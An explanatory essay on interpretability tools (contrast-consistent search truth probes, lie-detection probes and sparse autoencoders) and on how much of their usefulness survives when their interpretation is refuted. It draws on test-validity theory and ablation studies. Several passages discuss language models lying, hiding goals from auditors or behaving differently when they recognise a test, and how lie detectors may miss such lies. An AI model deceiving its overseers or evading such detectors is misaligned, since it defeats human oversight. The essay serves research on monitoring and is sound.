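# Testing whether a research tool's usefulness depends on a refuted interpretation

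## What a truth probe claims, and what is left when the claim fails

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally to label statements true or false. Researchers are interested in such probes because a model trained to imitate human text will repeat human misconceptions, and one trained to win the approval of human raters may produce falsehoods that the raters cannot catch. If the model still has some internal record of which statements are true, a probe that finds this record provides a separate check on the output. When the probe and the output disagree, the model may be lying.

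Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a widely discussed probe of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS), and suggested that techniques like it might be able to detect lies. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google (2023) refuted the claim that had motivated CCS in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that the property CCS searches for is not specific to knowledge, and in their experiments the method sometimes found something else entirely. They nonetheless allowed that part of the method "may still serve as a useful interpretability tool".

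People often say that a tool is still useful after its rationale has failed, and sometimes they are right. But the evidence that the tool is useful may count as evidence only if we assume the rationale was sound.

### Tool, interpretation and use

A *tool* is a procedure, such as CCS, that others can run and whose output they rely on. An *interpretation* is a claim about what the tool's output measures or why the tool works. For CCS, the claim is that the score tracks what the model takes to be true. A *use* is a task or decision for which somebody relies on the output.

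A tool has *independent value* for a use if the evidence that it is useful holds whether or not the interpretation is true. It has *inherited value* for that use if we have no reason to expect it to be useful unless the interpretation is true. The same tool can have independent value for one use and inherited value for another.

Suppose a probe sorts a thousand labelled film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy, and a company wants to sort more reviews of the same kind. The company doesn't need to know what the probe measures, because the probe was tested on the task the company cares about. Now suppose a safety team asks a model whether it has hidden a flaw in its code, and treats a low truth score from the same probe as a sign of lying. Nobody has tested the probe on questions like that, so the 90% gives the team a reason to trust it only if a single quantity, truth as the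 model sees it, determines the score on both tasks.

AI companies face this gap in practice. In 2026, after some negative results, Anthropic asked on its Alignment Science blog how useful its interpretability tools are. It noted that the right answers for its test came from sampling the model. In its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, the company typically uses such tools where no right answers are available.

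### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) gives list lengths of 1,024 and 4,096 for two of the models in the original CCS experiments. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space is a way of weighting the numbers.

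A *linear probe* takes a weighted sum of the activations and squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. With $\phi$ for the activations, $\theta$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant, the probe's score is

$$p = \sigma(\theta^\top \phi + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes to study what the individual layers of a network contribute. Researchers normally train a probe on labelled examples of some property, which can be as simple as the number of lines in a piece of code, an example mentioned in *LPASS* (2025), a work on finding software vulnerabilities with language models. If the trained probe does well on new examples, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to predict the property in those examples. This does not show that the model uses that information,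 or that the probe has found the property itself. The probe may instead have found another property that happened to accompany it in the training data.

A detector produces scores, which need a threshold to become verdicts. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the detector separates positive from negative cases without needing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative case, with ties counting as half. Suppose a lie detector gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest statements the scores 0.5 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement, the exception being 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1. A detector with an AUROC of 0 ranks every pair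 backwards, so it is as informative as a perfect one if you know to reverse its scores. Calculating the AUROC requires already knowing which statements were lies.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid using labels. Nobody can supply labels for questions beyond human knowledge. Even on easy questions, labels record what people believe, so a probe trained on them might learn how the model represents human opinion. Schouten and Bloem (2025) write in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that a method without labels has the advantage of not assuming that the model's truth values agree with those of human annotators.

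CCS starts from a set of yes-or-no questions. The researcher turns each question $q_i$ into a *contrast pair* by appending "Yes" to get $x_i^+$ and "No" to get $x_i^-$. For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair. One is true and the other false, but the researcher does not need to know which.

The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the activations $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$, usually at the last token. These differ in two obvious ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which is of no interest, and one is true while the other is false. To get rid of the uninteresting difference, Burns and colleagues normalise the two groups separately, subtracting from each the group's own mean:

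$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-.$$

They also rescale the activations, though they regard this as inessential.

Next comes a linear probe on the normalised activations, which assigns each text a score $p$, meant as the probability that the text is true. In place of labels, training uses two requirements that probabilities of truth ought to meet. A statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1:

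$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[\,p(x_i^+) - \bigl(1 - p(x_i^-)\bigr)\right]^2.$$

A probe could satisfy this by answering 0.5 to everything, so a further term penalises pairs in which neither score is close to 0:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\left\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\right\}^2.$$

The CCS loss is the sum of the two terms, averaged over all pairs, and training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to make it small. If a probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a score of 0.9 and the "No" version 0.2, the consistency term is $(0.9-0.8)^2 = 0.01$, the confidence term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the pair contributes 0.05. If the probe gave both versions 0.5, the pair would contribute 0.25.

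To get an answer out of the trained probe, one averages the two estimates it gives of the probability of "Yes":

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p(x_i^+) + \bigl(1 - p(x_i^-)\bigr)\right].$$

For the cats this is $(0.9+0.8)/2 = 0.85$, above 0.5, so the answer is yes.

A high score can be read as "yes" only if high scores mean "true", and the loss does not determine whether they do. A perfectly consistent probe has the same loss as its mirror image, which gives the high scores to the false statements. Burns and colleagues described a way to orient the probe without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so their conjunction is false, and the group the probe puts the conjunction in is the group of false statements. In their evaluations, however, they used the test labels to score the predictions under both orientations and kept the higher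 accuracy. Roger points out that accuracy measured this way cannot fall below 50%.

### What Burns and colleagues claimed for it

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered an average of 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any lean towards one answer. The averages exclude a sixth model because it had been trained on most of the datasets. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, which the paper treats as a ceiling.

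The argument relied more on two further results. In the first, each question was preceded by a string of absurd answers, including one that said telescopes work by means of beams emitted from the eye. This cut the direct-answer accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to represent correct answers that it did not output. But Burns and colleagues add in a footnote that a prefix of *correct* answers had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, rather than the falsehoods. In the second result, a probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other tasks. Burns and colleagues concluded that models may have a representation of truth that does not depend on the task, and that CCS may approximately find it.

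The interpretation rests on the premise that truth satisfies consistency conditions that few other features of a language model are likely to satisfy. If so, a direction that meets the conditions probably represents truth or one of a few other features. Burns and colleagues extend this reasoning to lying. They imagine a model trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players profit from deceiving each other, and suggest that a technique like CCS may still reveal the model's lies by finding representations of truth that contradict what it says. They said they had not tried this and knew of no existing test for active lying, and they named lie detection as a good stress test for future work.

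The accuracies were measured on ordinary question sets whose answers people already know, but the proposed use is on deceptive models and, in the long run, questions that nobody can check. The premise about consistency was the main reason to expect success on those question sets to carry over to the proposed use.

### The theorem

Farquhar and colleagues challenged the premise directly. Their Theorem 1 applies to any rule $h$ that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, even an arbitrary one. A probe that gives the "Yes" text the score $h(q_i)$ and the "No" text the score $1 - h(q_i)$ attains the lowest possible CCS loss, and its averaged prediction for each question is $h(q_i)$.

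The proof is a substitution into the formulas above. For example, let $h$ be 1 if the question begins with a vowel and 0 otherwise.

| Question | $h$ | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Prediction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 0 | $(1-1)^2=0$ | $0^2=0$ | Yes | Yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 1 | 1 | 0 | $(1-1)^2=0$ | $0^2=0$ | Yes | No |
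| Can penguins fly? | 0 | 0 | 1 | $(0-0)^2=0$ | $0^2=0$ | No | No |
| Does ice float on water? | 0 | 0 | 1 | $(0-0)^2=0$ | $0^2=0$ | No | Yes |

The vowel probe has a total loss of zero, but it answers only two of the four questions correctly, which is no better than chance. A probe that answered all four correctly would also have a loss of zero, so training on this loss does not favor either one.

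A second theorem covers real probes, whose scores are always strictly between 0 and 1. It uses a corrected confidence term that rewards scores near 1 as well as scores near 0. Given any probe and any labelling of the questions, we can replace both of the probe's scores $p$ with $1-p$ wherever its answer disagrees with the labelling. The resulting probe has the same loss and reproduces the labelling.

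The theorems prove only that such probes exist as assignments of scores to texts. As Farquhar and colleagues say, the theorems do not prove that a weighted sum of activations can produce those scores, or that training would arrive at them. In the vowel example, a plain vowel detector would do badly because it would score both versions of the cat question 1, for a loss of 2 on that pair. The zero-loss probe has to combine the first letter of the question with the last word of the text, and whether a linear probe can get that combination from the activations depends on the particular model.

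An unrestricted probe trained with labels could also give any answers on new questions, so a defender of CCS might object that the theorem proves too much. But labels at least determine the answers on the training questions, which the CCS loss does not do.

The theorem does rule out arguing from the loss to the interpretation. If CCS finds truth, the reason cannot be the consistency requirement and must be which directions training happens to favour for a given model and prompt. In a companion post on the Alignment Forum, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues treat this as an empirical question about "inductive biases", the built-in leanings of a learning method, and argue that the burden of proof is on those who expect linear probes to discover knowledge. The evidence about those leanings is not encouraging. In experiments with planted distractions, Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS picked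 up a random word or a fictional character's opinion. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards the directions that vary most in the data, and Roger found more than twenty mutually perpendicular probes of similar accuracy on most datasets.

### What may still be useful

The 71.2% result still holds for the ten datasets and five models, whatever the probe was tracking. But we no longer have the reason to expect a similar result on a lying model.

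The Google paper ends with a favorable remark about constructing contrastive activations. This is the first stage of CCS and doesn't include the loss that the theorems discredit, so it is a different tool from the one refuted. The only use the remark gives for it is "interpretability". In the companion post, the same researchers assessed CCS itself. They had tried to build a deception detector with it by comparing what the probe elicited with what the model stated, and they came away more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for implementing alignment strategies. The two statements are compatible, but someone who remembers only that "the tool is still useful" could easily assume that the approval of contrast pairs extends to lie detection.

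Whether the remark is right depends on what the contrast pairs are used for. If the goal is to sort questions of a familiar type, a modest set of labelled examples will show whether the pairs help, without any theory of what they capture. But the pairs help find out what a model knows only if the difference between the two activations mainly reflects a difference in truth. Burns and colleagues expected this because the two texts are otherwise almost identical. So for this purpose, the part of the method that people propose to keep still relies on part of the original interpretation, which needs its own evidence.

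Researchers still use CCS in both ways. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models represent correctness, includes CCS among several simple label-free methods used as baselines. This comparison requires only scoring CCS against known answers. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, apply CCS to pairs of harmful and harmless statements and treat the resulting number as the model's internal estimate of truth. They can check against labels how well the scores separate the two kinds of statement, but concluding that a model *believes* the harmless ones requires the old interpretation. They cite the criticism of CCS but continue to use it.

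### Sparse autoencoders

A similar question arises for the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a tool with a much broader aim. Researchers find that most single units in a language model respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, is superposition: the model encodes more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. An SAE is a second, small network meant to separate these features by rewriting each list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary of directions. In the standard form, given in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an encoder computes how strongly each item is present, $c = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc})$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. A decoder then rebuilds $x$ from $c$. Training rewards accurate rebuilding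 and penalises the use of many items at once. The interpretation is that the dictionary items are the concepts the model itself works with. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) states the aim formally: the activations are sums of unknown "ground truth" features of the network, and for each of these the dictionary should contain an item that approximately matches it. But the training objective measures only how accurately and sparingly the dictionary rebuilds the activations, not whether its items match those features, so a low loss cannot by itself show that the items are the model's own concepts.

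## Writing out the argument from test score to use

Educational testers faced this problem long before language models existed. Suppose a university uses a mathematics test to decide which students may skip the introductory course, and someone then shows that the test does not measure mathematical ability. Whether the university should drop the test depends on its reasons for basing the decision on the scores.

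Michael Kane of the Educational Testing Service described how to write this down in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The tester first sets out an *interpretation/use argument*, a list of the inferences and assumptions that lead from a person's answers to a claim or decision about that person, and then judges whether each is plausible. In a commentary on the paper, Brennan (2013) names four common inferences. *Scoring* turns the student's answers into a mark. *Generalization* uses that mark to estimate the student's average mark on similar tests. *Extrapolation* uses that average to predict how the student will do in the second-year course, and a *decision rule* turns the prediction into permission to skip. If any of these inferences fails, this argument no longer supports the decision.

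Evidence that strongly supports one inference can be of no use in supporting another. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for people who test with simulations, lists rater training as evidence for scoring, sample size for generalization, and the authenticity of the setting for extrapolation. Scores from a long and carefully marked test may still be of no use in predicting how students will do in the second-year course.

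### The argument for a lie probe

Suppose a team has tested a probe on a model whose instructions told it either to answer honestly or to lie. The probe caught 90% of the lies and flagged 1% of the honest answers. The team now wants to use it to flag lies that the model tells for its own reasons, for example to hide an aim it picked up in training. The argument looks like this:

| Inference | What has to be true | Does it need "the probe tracks what the model believes"? |
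|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from activations to "90% of lies caught" | The threshold is right, and the answers labelled as lies are lies | No, though the labels need a separate claim about belief |
| Generalization: to more lies told under instruction | The test answers are a fair sample | No |
| Extrapolation: to lies told for the model's own reasons | Whatever the probe responded to in the test is also present in these lies | Yes, unless someone has tested it on such lies |
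| Decision: from a flag to an action | Errors are rare enough, or cheap enough, for this action | Depends on the action |

Researchers can find and fix mundane scoring mistakes without a theory of what a probe measures. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of lie detectors, found that the released code did not set the threshold as the 2025 paper described. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

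Generalization is ordinary statistics. If the 90% comes from $n = 1{,}000$ independently sampled lies, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.0095,$$

so the long-run rate on lies of this kind is probably between 88% and 92%. The catch is the word "independently". One test set that Cooney and colleagues built has about 5,000 samples but only 64 prompts that induce lying and 64 that induce honesty. For predicting how a detector will do on a new prompt, the effective sample may be closer to 64 than to 5,000.

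This argument needs the interpretation to extrapolate from the test to the new use. In the team's test, every lie followed an instruction to lie and no honest answer did. The probe may be responding to a conflict between what the model believes and what it states. In that case the reason for the lie shouldn't matter much, and 90% is a sensible first guess for the new use. But the probe may just be responding to the instruction, which would be absent when the model lies unprompted. The test result fits both explanations equally well. There is some reason to worry, since the probes that Cooney and colleagues tested did much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie.

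We can find where an argument depends on an interpretation by removing the interpretation and checking what else supports each inference. If the team had a few hundred correctly labelled lies of the new kind, it could measure the catch rate on those and would no longer need a theory to justify the extrapolation. The team needs the interpretation because nobody has collected those data. For lie probes, the data are hard to get because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, we lack examples of highly capable models lying strategically about their goals.

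### Other places where the claim enters

The labels in the test already involve a claim about what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, so someone has to establish the model's belief before labeling a statement a lie. For their instructed lies, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. But they warn that a role-play prompt may lead the model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case its answer is not a lie. These claims are about the model, so they can survive the refutation of a claim about the probe, unless the labels came from another probe that rests on the same theory.

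People can also introduce the interpretation when they describe the output, for example by shortening the measurement "This answer scored above a threshold that 1% of honest test answers exceeded" to "The model is lying." The decision-maker is likely to hear the shorter version, but it claims much more, and Kane argues that more ambitious claims need more support.

Sometimes the interpretation is the reason for choosing one tool over another. A team that has labels might choose CCS over a more accurate probe trained on those labels, hoping that CCS will find what the model itself represents as true. If that interpretation is refuted, the team loses its main reason to prefer CCS.

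Finally, a claim can affect people who believe it, whether or not it is true. A suspect who thinks a polygraph can detect lies may confess before the machine has measured anything. A tool can be useful in this way even if the interpretation is false, as long as people don't hear that it is. Belief in a tool can also do harm. An engineer who thinks a probe reads the model's mind may stop looking for problems when the probe raises no alarm. Stating the intended meaning carefully only partly protects against this. *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* criticizes validity research for concentrating on the interpretations that test developers intend, when users often interpret scores differently.

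### An invented example

Suppose a probe is meant to label statements true or false, but it actually detects, without error, whether a statement is what most people would say. Its developers test it on trivia questions, where the popular answer is correct in 95 of 100 cases. A company then uses it on questions that often mislead people, where the popular answer is correct in only 40 of 100.

For comparison, imagine another probe that really does track truth but makes random errors in 5% of cases, wherever it is used.

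| What the probe tracks | Accuracy in the test | Accuracy in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Popular opinion | 95/100 = 95% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Truth, with random errors | 95/100 = 95% | 95/100 = 95% |

In the field the popular-opinion probe does worse than a coin toss, yet nobody could tell the two probes apart by their test scores. In terms of Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{truth} \mid \text{score})}{P(\text{opinion} \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{truth})}{P(\text{opinion})} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{truth})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{opinion})},$$

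and the last fraction is 1, because both probes are equally likely to get any given score on the trivia. A larger test of the same kind doesn't help: with 10,000 trivia questions, each probe would get about 9,500 right. The individual mistakes are different, since one probe fails exactly where popular opinion is wrong, but the total hides this, and you would have to suspect popular opinion before you thought to look.

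Suppose that before the test the company is 70% confident that its probe tracks truth, and thinks the only alternative is that it tracks popular opinion. The test doesn't change that confidence, so the company should expect an accuracy in the field of $0.7 \times 95\% + 0.3 \times 40\% = 78.5\%$. If someone then refutes the claim that the probe tracks truth, the expected accuracy falls to 40%, even though the test result hasn't changed. Real refutations usually leave several candidates for what the tool is tracking, and then the company can't put a figure on its accuracy in the field.

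### Why the same tool can fare differently in two uses

If the company had only wanted to sort more trivia of the same kind, it would have expected 95% both before and after the refutation. The argument for that use requires only scoring and generalization, so the probe's value for trivia is independent of the refuted claim. The argument for using the probe on the misleading questions also requires an extrapolation that only the refuted claim supported, so its value there is inherited. We therefore can't say whether the probe is still useful without naming the use, which fits Kane's view that we validate proposed interpretations and uses rather than the test itself.

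Some specialists doubt that interpretation and use can be separated this neatly. Shepard (2016) criticises a well-known table by Samuel Messick, which has interpretation and use on one axis and evidence and consequences on the other, for creating false dichotomies between things that are "inherently entwined". Lie probes partly support this criticism, since their labels already include a claim about belief. But not every use needs every part of the interpretation. The trivia sorter, for example, needs correct answers to trivia but no account of belief. Shepard also credits Kane's approach with showing which claims are most critical to investigate, and crossing out the interpretation is one way to find them.

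Borsboom and Markus make a different objection in *Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013). Kane ties validity to how well the evidence supports a claim, but a well-supported claim can be false. Their example is the measurement of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning materials gave off. The evidence for it was strong in the eighteenth century, so Kane's account seems to imply that the interpretation of those measurements was valid, even though phlogiston does not exist. When a tool's interpretation has been refuted, we therefore need to know which parts of the case for the tool depended on the refuted claim, not just that the case was once strong.

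### Weak hope and strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two things people might want from lie detectors. Under the *weak hope*, a detector is one of several tools in an audit, and it can be useful even if it picks up something that merely correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the *strong hope*, the detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, such as "model M does not believe it has goal G", with a probability of at least 95%.

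There are reasons to care about each. The weak hope matters because audits are meant to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes, and because a model might have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it, even if it were honest. But the most dangerous models may have to be aware of their goal in many situations to pursue it without being caught. Also, a single bad action may be a mistake that won't recur, while evidence of a bad goal behind it suggests that more harm will follow.

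The strong hope is very sensitive to the extrapolation. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that if it has one it will certainly deny it. We ask, it denies having the goal, and the probe does not flag the answer. If the probe misses 10% of such lies and flags 1% of honest denials, the chance that the goal is there anyway is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.99} \approx 4.1\%,$$

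which is just good enough for a 95% claim. If the probe really misses 60% of lies of this kind, the same silence leaves a chance of about 21%. The 10% came from instructed lies, and only the interpretation gave us a reason to use it here.

A detector of something correlated with lying could in principle support a claim about beliefs, if we knew that the correlation was strong enough in the cases we care about. To know that, we would need cases of that kind where we had already established what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues call this circular, because establishing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. The full argument they sketch from a detector's error rate to a claim about belief also needs other assumptions, including that the model does not make its lies easier to detect when it recognises a test. Without independent evidence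 about beliefs, a detector known only to track a correlate of lying can't support the strong hope.

The weak hope requires much less. Suppose 50 of 10,000 transcripts contain serious misbehaviour, and a detector flags only 20% of these, along with 1% of the rest. An auditor who reads all of the roughly 110 flagged transcripts will find 10 of the bad ones. Reading 110 transcripts at random would find about 0.5 on average. The detector is therefore a great help here even though it misses four in five bad transcripts, and it hardly matters what it measures.

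But the detector only helps if it still flags 20% of bad transcripts in the field. If it flags them there at the same 1% rate as the others, its flags are no better than a random selection, and if it flags them less often, it steers the auditor away from them. So the weak hope also depends on an extrapolation, but one that is easier to test, because researchers only have to show that the detector helps catch bad behaviour, without showing anything about beliefs. They can test this on a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Whether the result carries over to a model that became dangerous in some other way is still an open question, and saying "it's only a correlate" does not answer it.

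### Checked outputs and trusted outputs

A use depends less on the interpretation when someone checks every output before acting on it than when people trust the output, because the check provides separate evidence for each case. For example, if a probe marks lines of code as likely bugs and an engineer reproduces each bug before changing anything, a bad probe wastes the engineer's time but does not lead the engineer to change code that has no bug.

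Trusting a lie probe's flags can be a mistake even when the interpretation is true. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie and the probe does as well in the field as in the team's test. Out of 100,000 answers, it will flag 90 of the 100 lies and 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. That may be accurate enough for choosing which answers to read, but it is far too inaccurate for automatically punishing the model. Kane argues more generally that validating an interpretation does not validate a use based on it.

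The check has to be independent of the claim in doubt. A second probe that relies on the same theory can't independently confirm the first probe's flag, and neither can a reviewer who has already seen the score and believes it. Claims about a model's beliefs are especially hard to check because there may be no independent way to do it.

Auditors can also easily forget to check the unflagged transcripts. An auditor who reads only the flagged ones is trusting the detector about the rest. In the transcript example, the rest include 40 of the 50 bad transcripts, even when the detector works as expected. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would give some idea of how many bad ones the detector misses, without any theory of what it measures.

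## Removing the part of the method that embodies the claim

Crossing out an interpretation on paper shows which inferences depend on it. Sometimes we can also remove the claim from the tool itself. Many tools have a component that is there only because of what their inventors believed, such as the consistency loss in CCS. We can replace that component with something neutral or random and rerun the original test to see how much of the score depended on it. Machine learning researchers call this an ablation study, and psychotherapy researchers call it a dismantling study when they do it to treatments.

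Judging the result requires a floor, meaning the score that a useless method would get. If the full tool scores $A$, the stripped version $A_0$ and the useless method $F$, the share of the performance that survives is

$$\frac{A_0 - F}{A - F}.$$

If the tool scores about as well without the component, its original score was never evidence that the component does what its inventors claimed. This result does not show how the tool would do on a different task.

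### CCS without its loss

Burns and colleagues ran this experiment on their own method. They kept the contrast pairs, dropped the loss, and took the difference between the two normalised activations for each question. In one version, they replaced the loss with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the direction along which the differences vary most. Each question's answer then depended on whether its difference fell above or below zero along that direction. In another version, they searched for a direction along which the differences form two clumps. Over the same five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2%, the clump search 69.8% and PCA 69.2%.

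How much survived depends heavily on the floor:

| Floor | Share kept by PCA | Share kept by the clump search |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 69.2/71.2 = 97% | 69.8/71.2 = 98% |
| Guessing (50%) | 19.2/21.2 = 91% | 19.8/21.2 = 93% |
| Asking the model directly (67.2%) | 2.0/4.0 = 50% | 2.6/4.0 = 65% |

The first row is misleading, since by that measure random guessing would keep 70% of CCS's performance. Guessing is the right baseline for testing whether the stripped method finds anything related to the correct answers. But to measure what a probe adds to the model's own output, the baseline should be 67.2%, and PCA then loses half of CCS's advantage.

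The difference between PCA and CCS also varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. PCA was more accurate than CCS on RoBERTa (64.6% against 62.1%) but less accurate on T5 (66.7% against 71.5%). On T0, the model that Burns and colleagues left out of the averages, PCA scored only 58.9% against 77.6% for CCS. So something in CCS that PCA lacks matters for some models, though it need not be the consistency requirement. For example, CCS also learns the constant $b$, whereas the PCA version fixes its cut-off at zero.

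Still, most of the accuracy above chance came from the contrast pairs. The pairs could do almost as well without the consistency loss, so the 71.2% does not show that the loss had singled out the truth.

### The loss in disguise

PCA has no consistency term, but it favours consistency anyway. Write $X$ for the score that a direction gives the "Yes" text and $Y$ for the score it gives the "No" text. PCA picks the direction, among all those of a fixed length, for which the variance of $X - Y$ is largest. The normalisation has already subtracted the means, so $X$ and $Y$ both average zero, and

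$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = E\left[(X-Y)^2\right] = \underbrace{E[X^2] + E[Y^2]}_{\text{confidence}} \; \underbrace{-\,2E[XY]}_{\text{consistency}}.$$

The first part is large when the scores are far from zero, and the second is large when the two texts of a pair get scores of opposite sign. A pair with scores of 0.9 and −0.8 adds $1.7^2 = 2.89$ to the average, while a pair with 0.9 and 0.8 adds only 0.01. This is closely linked to CCS, because with $b = 0$ the CCS requirement $p(x^+) = 1 - p(x^-)$ holds exactly when $X = -Y$.

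The two objectives differ, since a pair with scores of 2 and 0 contributes as much to the variance as a pair with 1 and −1, although only the second is consistent. But they are similar enough that the comparison can't show whether consistency matters. It shows only that this way of enforcing consistency is unnecessary.

The objection that refuted the original claim also applies to PCA. On a balanced set of questions, the vowel rule that satisfied the CCS loss, with scores of 1 and −1, gives a variance of 4, the same as the correct answers would. Replacing CCS with PCA keeps the refuted premise, because PCA on contrast pairs finds truth only if truth is what varies most between the two texts.

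### Probes that nobody trained

Skipping the training altogether removes more of the method. For *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger measured the accuracy of CCS probes at their random starting values, before any training for confidence or consistency. They averaged 75% on some easy datasets.

A little of this comes from the evaluation, which keeps the better of the two orientations. If a probe guessed at random on 400 test questions, the better orientation would be right about 52% of the time on average. The other 23 points must come from the activations. Where true and false texts differ strongly, even a random direction usually aligns slightly with that difference, and the evaluation then uses the labels to choose which end means "true".

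Burns replied in the comments that random probes are a better floor than 50%, but doubted that they would do so well on most models and datasets. Burns also objected to Roger's summary that CCS beats random probes "but not by a huge margin". In the plotted results, CCS got about 95% where random probes got 75%, a fivefold reduction in errors from 25% to 5%. By the formula above, the random probes kept $(75-50)/(95-50) = 56\%$ of the gain over guessing. The fivefold reduction matters to someone who has to act on every answer, but the 56% matters more to someone who wants to treat high accuracy as a sign that training found a special direction, because more than half of the gain was available without any training.

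Roger also tried removing the direction that CCS had found. After training one probe, Roger trained another that had to be perpendicular to it, then another perpendicular to both, and so on for twenty rounds. Accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%.

Another of Roger's experiments is evidence against concluding that the first direction was unimportant. Roger removed the single direction joining the average activation of the true statements to that of the false ones, and the accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to about 50%. A toy case that Roger gives in the comments shows how both results can hold. Every true statement is at the point $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and every false one is at $(-1, -1, \dots, -1)$. Each coordinate alone separates them perfectly, so deleting one coordinate doesn't reduce accuracy. But deleting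 the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ moves every point to the origin, so the true and false statements can no longer be separated.

A component can look useless when it is removed if another part of the method duplicates its function. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the statistics behind interpretability research, describes the same problem in experiments that disable parts of a network, where the behaviour may not change because other pathways compensate.

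Burns said of the twenty probes that the original paper had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction. Many planes can pass between two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, and if the twenty probes sort statements in the same way, they are for practical purposes one feature. This seems geometrically right to me, but it is untested.

 Roger measured how accurate the probes were, not whether they agreed on individual questions, so the experiment can't distinguish twenty truth-like features from one.

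### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In a sparse autoencoder, the learned dictionary embodies the claim, because its items are supposed to be the model's own concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced parts of it with random numbers in three ways. With a *frozen decoder*, the dictionary directions are random and fixed, and only the encoder learns. With a *frozen encoder*, what each item responds to is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start out random and can move slightly, but their cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular).

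The main results look bad for SAEs because the random versions scored about as well as the fully trained ones. On interpretability, the random versions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the trained SAEs. For this score, one language model describes an item from the passages that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which new passages will activate it. On sparse probing, which tests how well a single item can identify a concept such as a news topic, the random versions scored 0.69 against 0.72. On causal editing, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. This test transfers item strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

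However, no single random version produced all of these figures. For one common type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the averages over three runs were:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
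| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder nearly matches full training on probing but does badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the opposite. Korznikov and colleagues tested 30 comparisons for statistical significance, and full training was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, in 21 for probing and in 20 for editing.

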